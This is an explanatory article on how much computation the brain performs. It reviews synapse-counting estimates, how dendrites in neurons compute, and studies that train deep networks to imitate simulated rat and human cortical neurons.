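# Neuron complexity, brain compute estimates and AI forecasts

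## What is a brain compute estimate, and where do neurons enter it?

A brain compute estimate is a figure for how fast a computer would have to calculate to do what a human brain does. The most common method counts the junctions between neurons and the signals that cross them, and it gives roughly 1e13 to 1e17 arithmetic operations per second (1e13 is a 1 followed by 13 zeros). Some neuroscientists hold that a single neuron computes as much as a small artificial neural network, and multiplying that across the whole brain gives 1e21 operations per second or more. AI forecasters have used both kinds of estimate, some to argue that the hardware for human-level AI was close and others to argue that it was many decades away.

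The estimates of 1e17 and 1e21 differ by a factor of ten thousand. Most of that difference depends on how much processing a neuron does between receiving its inputs and sending its output.

### Neurons, synapses and FLOPs

A neuron is a cell specialised for receiving and sending signals. Its dendrites, which branch out from the cell body, receive most of the incoming signals. A long fibre called the axon carries the outgoing signal away and splits at its far end, where its branches meet the dendrites of other neurons at junctions called synapses.

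The signalling is partly electrical and partly chemical. Inputs to a neuron raise or lower the voltage across its outer membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a brief pulse, the neuron's output spike, runs down the axon. At a synapse, the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and shift the voltage of the receiving neuron. Neuroscientists summarise the expected size of that shift in one number, the synaptic weight, and much of what they call learning is change in these weights.

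The units in artificial neural networks are crude versions of this cell, with no shape or branches. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. FLOPs is the plural, and FLOP/s means FLOPs per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives about 1e14 FLOP/s for a V100, a graphics processor that then cost around $10,000, and about 4e17 FLOP/s for Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost around $1 billion. Rating a brain in FLOP/s doesn't assume that neurons do floating-point arithmetic.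 The unit also doesn't measure memory or the speed at which data moves, which often limit a real machine before arithmetic does. Carlsmith assumes enough of both.

### The synapse-counting estimate

Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He consulted more than 30 experts. The report's central calculation multiplies three numbers.

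The brain has about 100 billion neurons, each usually estimated to have 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, which gives 1e14 to 1e15 synapses in total. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify the familiar figure of 86 billion neurons, and that estimates run from 61 to 99 billion. That range hardly matters in a calculation that rounds to the nearest factor of ten, but the tenfold uncertainty about synapses per neuron does.

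The next quantity is the number of spikes that reach a synapse each second. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used averages of 10 or even 100. The main reason to use a lower average is the brain's limited energy supply. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 calculation by Lennie, who used the energy each spike requires to estimate an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Lennie found that at 1.8 spikes per second per neuron, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Electrode recordings suggest higher rates, but they probably favour active cells and miss the many that rarely fire. Carlsmith uses a range of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

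The last number is how many FLOPs it takes to process each spike that arrives at a synapse. Carlsmith's low estimate is one FLOP. A spike either arrives or does not, so the computer doesn't need to multiply and only adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's running total. His high estimate is 100 FLOPs. The effect of a real synapse rises and fades over some milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar, in a 2010 estimate, allotted 40 FLOPs to modeling this. The rest allows for whatever else the simple picture omits.

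| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second, whole brain | 1e13 | 1e15 |
| FLOPs per spike through a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Brain compute estimate (FLOP/s) | 1e13 | 1e17 |

Many people have done a version of this calculation. Merkle got 1e16 operations per second in 1989, Bostrom got about 1e17 in 1998, and Tegmark got about 1e15 in 2017. Their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all used the same method and differed mainly in their synapse counts and firing rates. As Carlsmith also points out, if the method is wrong, all of these estimates are wrong.

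The method counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which on these figures happens once every one to ten seconds. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of a millisecond and one FLOP per update, the total starts at 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP per second. This raises the estimate by three or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) without changing any assumption about the biology.

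### The neuron that only adds

The receiving neuron adds little to this arithmetic. Its weighted inputs are summed, and it fires when the total passes a threshold. Neuroscientists call such a model a point neuron, because it treats the cell and all its branches as a single point. An input has the same effect wherever it arrives on the dendrites and whatever other inputs arrive nearby. For a point neuron with 1,000 inputs, the addition takes 1,000 FLOPs and the threshold rule, on a generous allowance, another 10, so the neuron's own processing makes up about one per cent of the total. The dispute over neuron complexity is about whether that share is right.

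It might seem safe to ignore neurons on numbers alone, since there are 1,000 to 10,000 synapses for every one of them. But a synapse costs something only when a spike arrives, at most about once a second on these figures, while a program may have to recalculate the state of a neuron a thousand times a second or more. The two ratios roughly cancel. Carlsmith therefore does not leave the neuron out, as a pure synapse count would, and gives it a separate budget. For 1e11 neurons:

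- a ReLU recalculated every 10 milliseconds comes to 1e13 FLOP/s;
- Izhikevich's simplified spiking model, at 13 FLOPs per millisecond, comes to about 1e15;
- the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane, needs about 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron and comes to about 1e17.

So the range of 1e13 to 1e17 still holds for fairly realistic models of how a neuron fires, and Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley figure is already higher than the brain's abilities require. But none of these three models includes dendrites.

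How much compute dendrites add to an estimate depends on how operations are counted. Carlsmith gives the 1,000-input neuron ten branches. Each branch adds up 100 inputs, applies its own 10-FLOP rule and passes the result to the cell body, which adds the ten results and applies a final rule. This raises the total from 1,010 FLOPs to 1,120, or by about 11 per cent. However, that comparison counts all 1,000 inputs at every step. If the computer processes only the spikes that arrive, a neuron with 1,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second, needs on average one addition per millisecond. Recalculating a hundred branch rules in that same millisecond would then increase the compute a hundredfold or more. Carlsmith notes that many models of dendrites use fewer branches than this, and that a program might not need to recalculate them at every step.

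How the compute per neuron enters the calculation can matter as much as how large it is. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) first estimates 1e9 FLOP/s for the fruit fly, assuming 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10 spikes per second. It then objects, reasonably, that this ignores computation within individual neurons, and multiplies by the 1.2 million FLOP/s of a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron to reach 1.2e15. But 1.2 million FLOP/s is the compute for one whole neuron, so it should be multiplied by the number of neurons, not by the 1e9 spikes that arrive at synapses each second. The paper's own assumptions imply about 100,000 neurons, which gives 1.2e11 FLOP/s, ten thousand times less. A model that divides each neuron into many electrical segments would need more compute, roughly in proportion to the number of segments, but then that number has to appear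 in the calculation.

### Simulating, using and sufficing

People who say that the brain "is" a certain number of FLOP/s may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

They may mean that *simulating* a brain takes that much compute. The amount then depends on how much detail the simulation keeps. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" for this reason, and cites a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom in which they range from 1e15 to 1e30 FLOP/s. Participants in the workshop behind that roadmap did not agree on a single level of detail. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, the three levels they found most plausible would need 1e18, 1e22 and 1e25 FLOP/s. A high estimate of this kind measures the compute needed to predict what a brain does. Carlsmith compares this to predicting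 a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer even though the hurricane cannot do a supercomputer's work.

People who give a compute figure for the brain may mean that the brain itself uses that much compute, as though it were a computer with a speed rating. Carlsmith doubts that this has a single answer, and compares it to asking how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to. Counting parts is an unreliable way to find out. A V100 chip has about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 1e9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and get 2e19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times more than the roughly 1e14 FLOP/s it actually performs. Engineers can correct that mistake because they designed the chip. Nobody has a design document for the brain, so an estimate based on synapses or the inner workings of neurons could be too high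 in the same way. It could also be too low if it leaves out something the brain depends on.

A brain compute estimate may instead describe how much compute would be enough for a computer, with the right software, to perform any cognitive task a person can. Carlsmith assesses this kind of claim and concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, with a probability below 10 per cent that more than 1e21 is required. Drexler, whose work AI Impacts also summarises, compared AI systems on narrow tasks with the neural tasks they resemble, and put the brain's "basic functional capacity" below 1e15. His approach doesn't require a model of a neuron. Even if an estimate of this kind is right, a more efficient design might need far less compute.

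The inference between the three claims runs in only one direction. If a simulation reproduced everything a person can do, that would prove that the compute it used is enough to match a person. But a proof that a faithful simulation needs 1e21 FLOP/s would not show that a machine needs 1e21 FLOP/s to think as well as a person, since the machine might work differently. Drawing that conclusion from the complexity of neurons also requires showing that the complexity contributes something useful that methods using less compute cannot match, which is much harder than showing that neurons are complex.

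### Running a system and training it

Every figure so far is for run-time compute, the rate at which a finished system has to calculate while it works. Developers first have to train the system by running it repeatedly on examples and adjusting its weights. Training compute is a total, measured in FLOPs, and it can be far larger than the compute needed for a single use. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 1e10 FLOPs to classify one picture and took about 1e19 to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from the company DeepMind, played nearly five million games against itself during training. A network that needs more compute to run also needs more to train, because training can involve running it millions of times. Even so, a computer fast enough to run a human-level system could exist well before anyone had the compute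 or the data to train one.

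## What can a neuron with dendrites compute that a simple unit cannot?

A point neuron responds to the weighted sum of its inputs, wherever on the cell they arrive. A real neuron's response also depends on which inputs share a branch, how close together in time they arrive, and whether the cell has just fired, so it can distinguish input patterns that no point neuron can tell apart. Experiments on brain tissue and detailed simulations support this well, but it is much less clear how often neurons in a living brain use this ability.

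Most of the research is on pyramidal neurons, the main type of neuron in the cortex. A pyramidal neuron has short basal dendrites around its cell body and a long apical dendrite that runs toward the surface of the brain, where it ends in a tuft of thin branches.

### From synapse to cell body

When a spike arrives at an excitatory synapse, channels open and positive ions flow into the dendrite, raising the voltage there. The current spreads along the branch and leaks out through the membrane, so the voltage change that reaches the cell body is smaller and slower than the one at the synapse. Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, use a decay length of about 200 micrometres, the distance over which a steady voltage falls to roughly 37 per cent of its starting value. Many synapses are farther from the cell body than that. *Highly attenuated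 dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo* (2026) describes measurements in the living mouse cortex that confirm that single inputs weaken greatly on the way.

A neuron with dendrites can compute more than a point neuron because its inputs interact. Attenuation alone would add little, since a modeller could reproduce it in a point neuron by giving distant synapses smaller weights. Excitatory current flows into a dendrite only while the local voltage is below a certain level, and each active excitatory synapse brings the voltage closer to that level. Two neighbouring inputs therefore deliver less than twice the current of one, while two inputs on separate branches barely affect each other. An inhibitory synapse can open a leak that drains current from inputs farther out on its own branch and leaves other branches almost unaffected.

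NMDA receptors have the opposite effect. They sit at many excitatory synapses, and at the neuron's resting voltage a magnesium ion blocks their channels, so little current passes even when the chemical signal arrives. If nearby inputs raise the local voltage, the ion leaves and current flows in, which raises the voltage further and unblocks more receptors. With enough inputs close together, this feedback produces a dendritic spike, which sustains itself for tens of milliseconds or longer.

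The effect is large in slices of rat cortex kept alive in a dish. Two weak inputs to the same thin branch add up. Two moderate inputs change the voltage at the cell body by about two and a half times the sum of their separate effects if they arrive within about 40 milliseconds of each other. Two strong inputs give somewhat less than their sum, because the branch is already close to its maximum. Blocking the NMDA receptors removes the boost in most neurons and reduces it in the rest. Inputs to different branches add almost exactly at nearly all strengths.

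Dendrites also contain sodium and calcium channels that open when the voltage rises, which can produce dendritic spikes. Sodium spikes last a few milliseconds. Calcium spikes usually last longer, and in large pyramidal neurons they tend to start high in the apical dendrite and can make the neuron fire a burst of output spikes. But a dendritic spike weakens as it travels, so it may raise the voltage at the cell body without making the neuron fire.

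An output spike starts near the cell body, at the beginning of the axon, and also travels backwards into the dendrites. Wong-Campos and colleagues tracked these returning spikes in living mice with a fluorescent voltage indicator. The spikes peaked about 1.5 milliseconds late at 50 micrometres from the cell body and 4 milliseconds late at 280 micrometres. In the distant dendrites, the first spike of a rapid series was about half the size of later ones. Spikes travelled into the dendrites best 50 to 100 milliseconds after the neuron began firing rapidly, then shrank slightly as the firing continued. *Dendritic excitations govern back-propagation via a spike-rate accelerometer* showed that in slices of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, a returning spike that meets fresh synaptic input can trigger a long-lasting rise in voltage and a burst of further output. The same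 input can therefore have different effects depending on when the neuron last fired. Returning spikes probably also matter for learning, because changes in synaptic weights depend partly on whether input and output coincide.

### The neuron as a two-layer network

Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, tested whether a short formula could stand in for all this machinery. They used a biophysical model, a detailed simulation of a neuron's shape, membrane and ion channels, in this case of a pyramidal neuron from the hippocampus. They activated dozens of synapses at high frequency, in different arrangements across the apical dendrites, and tried to predict how fast the simulated neuron would fire. Their formula has this form:

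firing rate = g( Σᵢ aᵢ · s( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ ) )

Here xᵢⱼ is the activity of synapse j on branch i, and wᵢⱼ is its weight. Each branch adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through s, an S-shaped function that stays low for weak input, rises steeply and then levels off. The cell body multiplies each branch's result by aᵢ, the strength of that branch's influence, adds the products and applies a final function g. This is the structure of an artificial neural network with one hidden layer, with the several dozen thin branches as hidden units. Without s, the formula reduces to that of a point neuron, because aᵢ and wᵢⱼ could be merged into a single weight for each synapse.

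The two-layer formula explained 94 per cent of the variance in the simulated neuron's average firing rate, against 82 per cent for a one-layer formula. Simple addition was therefore already a good predictor, and including the branches removed two thirds of the remaining error. The paper limits its conclusion to cases where average rates carry the information between neurons. *Tuft dendrites of pyramidal neurons operate as feedback-modulated functional subunits* compared the formulas in another simulated pyramidal neuron. For firing rates over half a second, the point neuron failed and two layers were enough. For brief, precisely timed inputs to the tuft, two layers also failed, and the model had to include feedback from the rest of the cell to the branches. The next section describes the much deeper networks used by researchers who later tried to predict each output spike to the millisecond.

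The second layer lets a neuron solve tasks that a point neuron can't. Suppose a neuron has four inputs of the same strength, which signal "red", "square", "blue" and "circle". It should fire for a red square or a blue circle, and stay silent for a red circle or a blue square. If "red" and "square" arrive on one branch and "blue" and "circle" on another, and each branch produces a dendritic spike only when both of its inputs are active, the neuron solves the task. A point neuron can't do this with any weights. To fire for the first two objects, it needs the weights of red and square to add up to more than the threshold, and those of blue and circle to do the same, so all four weights must total more than twice the threshold. To stay silent for the other two, it needs red plus circle and blue plus square to each total no more than the threshold, so the same four weights must total no more than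 twice the threshold, which contradicts the first requirement.

As the earlier ten-branch example showed, branches like these can add very little or a lot of arithmetic, depending on how a program's operations are counted.

### Exclusive-or in a human dendrite

Exclusive-or (XOR) is a logical operation that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. According to the review *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?*, the first artificial neural networks, called perceptrons, could compute AND, OR and NOT but not XOR, which required adding layers. XOR has since become a standard test of whether a unit can compute more than a point neuron.

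| Input X | Input Y | X XOR Y | Total input | Dendrite that responds most at threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No spike |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Large spike |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Large spike |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Small spike or none |

A point neuron must be silent in the first row, where the sum is zero, so its threshold cannot be below zero. It must fire in the second and third rows, so each weight must exceed the threshold on its own. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds the threshold, so the neuron fires in the last row, where it should be silent.

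The ordinary dendritic spikes in the two-layer model don't solve this problem if all the inputs are excitatory. The model's functions only rise with their input, so extra excitation can never reduce the output. Solving the problem requires either some inhibitory inputs or a branch that responds less when its input grows.

*Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (2020) describes dendrites of the second kind. Gidon and colleagues found them in human tissue studied outside the body, taken from layers 2 and 3, near the surface of the cortex. Most spikes are all-or-none, so a stronger stimulus doesn't change their size. The dendritic spikes in these neurons were largest when the stimulus only just reached the threshold, and shrank as it got stronger. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that the dendrites kept firing when the researchers blocked sodium from entering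 them but stopped when calcium was blocked, which identifies these as calcium spikes.

The recordings in tissue established an unusual relation between the strength of a stimulus and the size of a spike. The XOR result came from a computer model that the researchers built to reproduce this relation. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, reports that the model's apical dendrite produced a calcium spike when either of two input pathways was active, but not when both were. The model's cell body performed an OR, firing when either or both of its inputs were active. In the simulation, then, a dendrite computed XOR, but the neuron's output would do so only if the dendritic spikes controlled when the cell body fired.

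In the simulations of *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, adding calcium channels to a dendrite reproduced the rise and fall in its response, but whether it computed XOR depended on the timing of its inputs. Nobody has yet shown that a working brain delivers inputs with the right timing to these dendrites. Matthew Larkum, one of the researchers behind the 2020 discovery, said in a news item from ECN Berlin, a neuroscience centre, that the researchers lacked information on how the dendrites operate when the whole brain is active. He also said that almost nothing was known about them in other species, so it is unclear whether they are unique to humans.

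Popular accounts often stress that XOR was thought to need a network of neurons, but that network needs only two ReLU units. One computes X + Y, the other computes the amount by which X + Y exceeds 1, and subtracting twice the second from the first gives XOR. This takes only a handful of FLOPs, so the discovery on its own adds very little to a brain compute estimate, though it is good evidence against the point neuron as a description of human cells.

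### Recordings from living animals

A neuron in a slice has lost most of its normal input, and experimenters often stimulate it in ways that a brain might not. Recording from dendrites in a living animal is difficult because they are at most a few micrometres thick and the brain moves.

Smith, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *Dendritic spikes enhance stimulus selectivity in cortical neurons in vivo*, attached fine glass electrodes to dendrites in the visual cortex of awake and lightly anaesthetised mice. Many neurons in this area respond best to edges or stripes at one angle. The dendrites produced rapid spikes when the animal saw the neuron's preferred angle but not when it saw other angles (as summarised by Goetz, Groen and colleagues, 2015, in *Synaptic input patterns triggering local dendritic spikes in vivo*). When the experimenters suppressed the dendritic spikes, by blocking NMDA receptors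 from inside the cell or by lowering the cell's voltage, the response at the cell body became less selective. This suggests, more strongly than a correlation would, that dendritic amplification sharpens what the neuron signals. However, the dendritic spikes had the same preference as the neuron's output, so the experiment didn't show separate branches performing different computations.

Moore, Ravassard and colleagues (2017) recorded the highest rates of dendritic spiking, reported in *Dynamics of cortical dendritic membrane potential and spikes in freely behaving rats*. They implanted bundles of four fine wires in nine rats. Occasionally a dendrite seems to have become trapped between the wire tips and sealed in by the brain's supporting cells, which let the wires pick up its internal voltage without piercing it. This happened on about 2 per cent of recording days and produced 25 recordings,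 some lasting for days. The dendrites spiked about 7 times a second in deep sleep and 13 times a second when the rats moved about. According to the paper's summary, these rates are five times those of pyramidal cell bodies during sleep and ten times during exploration. However, the median rates during movement were 12.8 spikes a second for dendrites and 1.99 for cell bodies, a ratio of about six.

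The comparison is weakened because Moore and colleagues never measured a dendrite and its own cell body together. The cell-body rates come from other neurons, recorded with nearby wires, and they call the dendritic recordings "putative". They argue that the spikes started in the dendrites, because their shape matched simulated spikes from the farthest dendrites and the rates were too high for most of them to be output spikes travelling back from the cell body. That argument is reasonable, but it would fail if the method selected unusually active neurons.

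Wong-Campos and colleagues did record both ends of the same neuron at once, in layer 2/3 of the part of the mouse cortex that receives signals from the whiskers, and got a very different answer. In awake, resting mice they saw 3.25 isolated dendritic spikes a minute, compared with 77 output spikes a minute that travelled back into the dendrites. None of the isolated spikes led to an output spike. When a puff of air moved the whiskers, every fast dendritic spike they detected had started at the cell body.

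The two sets of results differ more than a hundredfold, since 12.8 spikes a second is 768 a minute. Movement cannot fully explain this, because the rats' dendrites also spiked more than 400 times a minute in deep sleep. The species, brain areas and probably the cell types differed, and the optical method reached no deeper than about 230 micrometres. Wong-Campos and colleagues also discuss the conflict with the 2013 visual cortex experiments, and leave open whether it comes from the brain area or the method. In those experiments, it was inferred that the spikes were local without recording the voltage of the cell body at the same time.

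This gap matters for compute estimates that count events. A neuron with a hundred independently spiking branches would generate over 1,000 dendritic spikes a second at the rats' rate, but about five at the mice's. The rats' figure exceeds the number of incoming spikes at 1,000 synapses that each receive one a second.

The mouse recordings don't rule out that dendrites help determine when a neuron fires. The air puffs also produced a slow rise in dendritic voltage that lasted about 400 milliseconds, much longer than the puff. NMDA receptors may have caused this rise, and it may have helped drive the bursts of output. But it spread across the whole apical tree, so the branches were not each responding separately. Voltages in distant branches also rose and fell largely together. Wong-Campos and colleagues attribute this mainly to similar inputs across the tree, because light aimed at one branch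 changed the voltage mostly in that branch. If so, the branches can act separately, but in a resting mouse their inputs are seldom different enough to make them do so.

Dendrites might act independently more often when an animal is engaged in a task. *Functional clustering of dendritic activity during decision-making* found that most calcium signals in the dendrites of mice making decisions coincided with activity across the whole cell, but signals related to the task still differed from branch to branch. Calcium is an imperfect guide to voltage, because calcium channels respond so steeply that a slight difference in voltage between two branches can become a large difference in calcium. Mesa (2026) reports more direct evidence in *Dendrites compute independently of cell body*, describing how Noguchi and colleagues used voltage imaging in the hippocampus to show that dendrites can act independently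 of the cell body.

Gable, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Tuft Dendrite Spikes Are Accompanied by Selective Input From Distinct Functional Networks*, imaged synapses on the tufts of large neurons in layer 5, deeper in the cortex, while mice licked left or right on cue. Synaptic activity rose for hundreds of milliseconds around the time of a dendritic spike, and the rise was highly specific to the dendrite that spiked. The uniform input in resting mice may therefore not be typical of a working cortex, or of its larger neurons.

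## How large a network does it take to imitate one cortical neuron?

Researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem used an artificial network of five to eight layers, with about 1,000 units, to predict when a simulated rat neuron would fire. People who say that one neuron is as complex as a small neural network usually have this result in mind. The network's size is an upper bound, because a smaller one might work as well. Most of the difficulty came from a single type of receptor. In 2026 the same group found human neurons harder to imitate than rat neurons, but they measured difficulty rather than FLOPs.

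### The simulated neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) describe the design in detail in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. Beniaguev and colleagues posted an earlier version in April 2019, and the journal *Neuron* published the final one under the same title in 2021.

Beniaguev and colleagues set out to imitate a biophysical model of a neuron, not a living cell. Hay and colleagues built the model in 2011 from the reconstructed shape of a large layer 5 pyramidal neuron from the part of the rat cortex that processes touch. It has 639 compartments and 12 kinds of ion channel, and its apical dendrite can produce calcium spikes. Beniaguev and colleagues put one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each compartment, giving the model 1,278 inputs.

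These synapses received random spikes at varying rates. At its highest, the total input equaled that of 8,000 excitatory synapses each receiving one spike a second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each receiving four, so each simulated synapse stood in for several real ones. The simulated neuron fired about once a second on average.

Nobody can yet record all the inputs and outputs of a real neuron, so the researchers used a simulation. In Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?*, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay cautions that the work compares one model with another. A real neuron may do things that the simulation leaves out. Its input also isn't random, and the recordings from resting mice suggest that its branches may often receive much the same signals.

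### The surrogate network and its score

A surrogate network is an artificial neural network trained to match the outputs of a biophysical model. This one received the same input spikes as the simulated neuron. For every millisecond, it had to predict the voltage at the cell body and whether the neuron would fire.

The design that worked is a temporal convolutional network. Its input is a grid with a row for each synapse and a column for each millisecond. Each unit in the first layer has a weight for every synapse at every millisecond in a recent window. It calculates its output for one window, then moves forward a millisecond and repeats the calculation with the same weights. A layer with 128 channels has 128 such units, each with its own weights, so it turns the grid of synapses into a grid with 128 rows. The next layer takes that grid as input, and so on. The last step turns the final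 grid into a spike probability and a voltage.

The neuron fires in only about one millisecond in a thousand, so a program that always predicted silence would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Beniaguev and colleagues therefore scored the predictions by AUC, the area under the curve that plots correctly detected spikes against false alarms. It equals the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without. Perfect prediction gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

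In the preprint, a network with seven layers of 128 channels reached an AUC of 0.9911 on simulations it had not seen in training. It also explained 94.6 per cent of the variance in the voltage. The published paper gives a range of five to eight layers. According to Quanta Magazine, these networks had up to 256 units per layer, and most had about 1,000 units altogether.

Quanta Magazine also describes the result as "99% accuracy at the millisecond level", which makes the fit sound closer than it was. An AUC of 0.9911 means that in an average second, the network gives about nine of the 999 milliseconds without a spike a higher score than the one with the spike. At the threshold the researchers chose, the network predicts about two false spikes a second, while the real neuron fires about once. But many of these errors may be very small errors in timing. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that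 a network that predicted every spike one millisecond late would get no hits on this measure, yet still be very good. They therefore also checked that the predicted spikes clustered closely around the real ones.

### What made the neuron hard to imitate

The seven-layer result is informative only if the same method needs fewer layers for a simpler neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues first tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron whose summed input leaks away over time, and found that a network with a single hidden unit was enough. They then simulated the layer 5 cell again without NMDA currents, keeping its shape and other channels the same.

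| Simulated neuron | Surrogate network | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses | 1 hidden unit | 0.9971 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA currents | 1 layer of 128 units | 0.9913 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA currents | 4 layers of 64 channels | 0.9959 |
| Layer 5 cell with NMDA currents | 1 layer of 128 units | 0.9769 |
| Layer 5 cell with NMDA currents | 7 layers of 128 channels | 0.9911 |

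When the cell had no NMDA currents, a one-layer network imitated it as well as a seven-layer network imitated the full cell. With the currents, a one-layer network made about 2.6 times as many ranking errors as the seven-layer one. So the NMDA currents were the main reason the cell was hard to imitate. The cell's elaborate shape and calcium spikes did not require a deep network by themselves, but they still had some effect, because the single-unit network that worked for the integrate-and-fire neuron failed on the layer 5 cell even without NMDA currents.

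The control doesn't show which property of the NMDA currents matters. Removing them stops neighbouring inputs from reinforcing each other, but it also shortens the cell's memory, because in the simulation an NMDA current fades over about 70 milliseconds and the remaining current over about 3. The surrogate for the cell without NMDA currents also gave almost no weight to synapses on the apical tuft, which suggests that these distant inputs had nearly stopped affecting the output. A shorter memory and fewer effective inputs probably also make a neuron easier to imitate.

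A small network can imitate the effect of NMDA receptors on a single branch. Beniaguev and colleagues activated nine synapses on one branch in a model of a mouse layer 2/3 neuron, and a network with one layer of four units reproduced the voltage at the cell body. One unit responded most when the synapses became active in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. The deep networks were needed only for a whole tree of such branches, with more than a thousand input channels.

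### What the number of layers means

Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound, because a much smaller network that imitates the simulated neuron equally well might exist that their training failed to find. They searched only two types of network, fully connected and temporal convolutional, and trained each candidate for two to seven days. They released their data so that others could look for smaller models, and researchers have since found much smaller ones, as a later section describes. The bound applies to the simulation at this level of accuracy and doesn't limit how complex a real neuron could be.

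The number of layers needed also depends on what counts as a good fit. If the threshold had been an AUC of 0.995, the one-layer network would have failed on the cell without NMDA currents and the seven-layer network on the full cell.

The number of layers in a network also doesn't measure how much computation it does. Michael London, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the relationship between the number of layers and complexity "is not obvious". A single layer might be enough if it had vastly more units, although it would probably need much more data and time to train. In the same article, Timothy Lillicrap of DeepMind suggested that if a neuron is like a five-layer network, an image-recognition network with 50 layers might be equivalent to ten neurons. That can only be true of depth, the number of steps in a row, because each of the 50 layers can contain thousands of units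 working in parallel, and ten neurons have nothing to match them.

### Human neurons compared with rat neurons

Beniaguev and colleagues suggested comparing types of neuron by the size of the surrogate network. The group later kept the network the same and measured how poorly it imitated each neuron. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues applied this method to 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a January 2025 preprint whose final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026.

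The researchers built a biophysical model for each neuron from its reconstructed shape, with three neurons per species from each of layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6. They placed one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every micrometre of dendrite, and adjusted the random input so that every model fired about once a second. Each model then ran through 12,000 simulations of ten seconds each. A temporal convolutional network with three layers of 128 channels learned to predict the output, and the researchers turned its AUC into a Functional Complexity Index (FCI):

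FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

The denominator equals 2, so an AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, an AUC of 0.99 gives 0.5 and an AUC of 0.9 gives 1. Each tenfold increase in the error, 1 − AUC, raises the index by 0.5.

Scores averaged 0.380 for the human neurons and 0.224 for the rat neurons. These averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997, so the network made roughly twice as many ranking errors on human neurons. The lowest human score, 0.315, was above the highest rat score, 0.251. Layer 5 neurons had the highest average score in rats, while layer 2/3 neurons had the highest in humans, in whom that layer is relatively thick.

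The researchers released the trained networks on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as *FCI neuron TCNs*. In the accompanying figures, the three-layer network's AUC ranged from 0.9928 to 0.9976 across all the neurons, higher than the 0.9911 that Beniaguev and colleagues had accepted as a good fit from a seven-layer network. The comparison is loose, because the newer models have simpler dendrites and received different input. Still, imitating these human neurons to the earlier standard does not take five to eight layers.

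A three-layer network can still be large. Each released network takes up 59 megabytes, which at four bytes per weight is about 15 million weights for only 384 hidden units. Most of the weights must be in the first layer, where every unit receives input from all the synapses over a stretch of time. Layer and unit counts don't show the number of weights, which matters a great deal when converting a surrogate into FLOP/s.

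### Why human neurons scored higher

To separate the effect of a neuron's shape from that of its synapses, Aizenbud and colleagues gave all 24 neurons rat synapses. The average difference between the species fell from about 0.16 to less than 0.04, though it remained statistically significant. Most of the human advantage in the index therefore came from the synapses.

The simulated human synapses have stronger currents than the rat ones, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage. Either change alone raised the index only slightly, but together they raised it a lot. In one simulated human neuron, the response at the cell body began to climb steeply once about 35 human synapses on the same branch were active together. With rat synapses, the response stayed roughly proportional to the input. When the researchers changed only the steepness and kept all the other human settings,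 the index still changed substantially. This fills part of the gap left by the earlier NMDA control, because it shows that the index depends on how the receptors respond to voltage as well as on how long their currents last.

The result depends on the models' settings for human synapses, which came from a 2018 study by Eyal and colleagues. Aizenbud and colleagues acknowledge conflicting evidence from a 2022 study by Testa-Silva and colleagues, which reported a high threshold for NMDA spikes in human layer 2/3 neurons. If the real receptors respond less steeply than the models assume, much of the difference between human and rat neurons could disappear.

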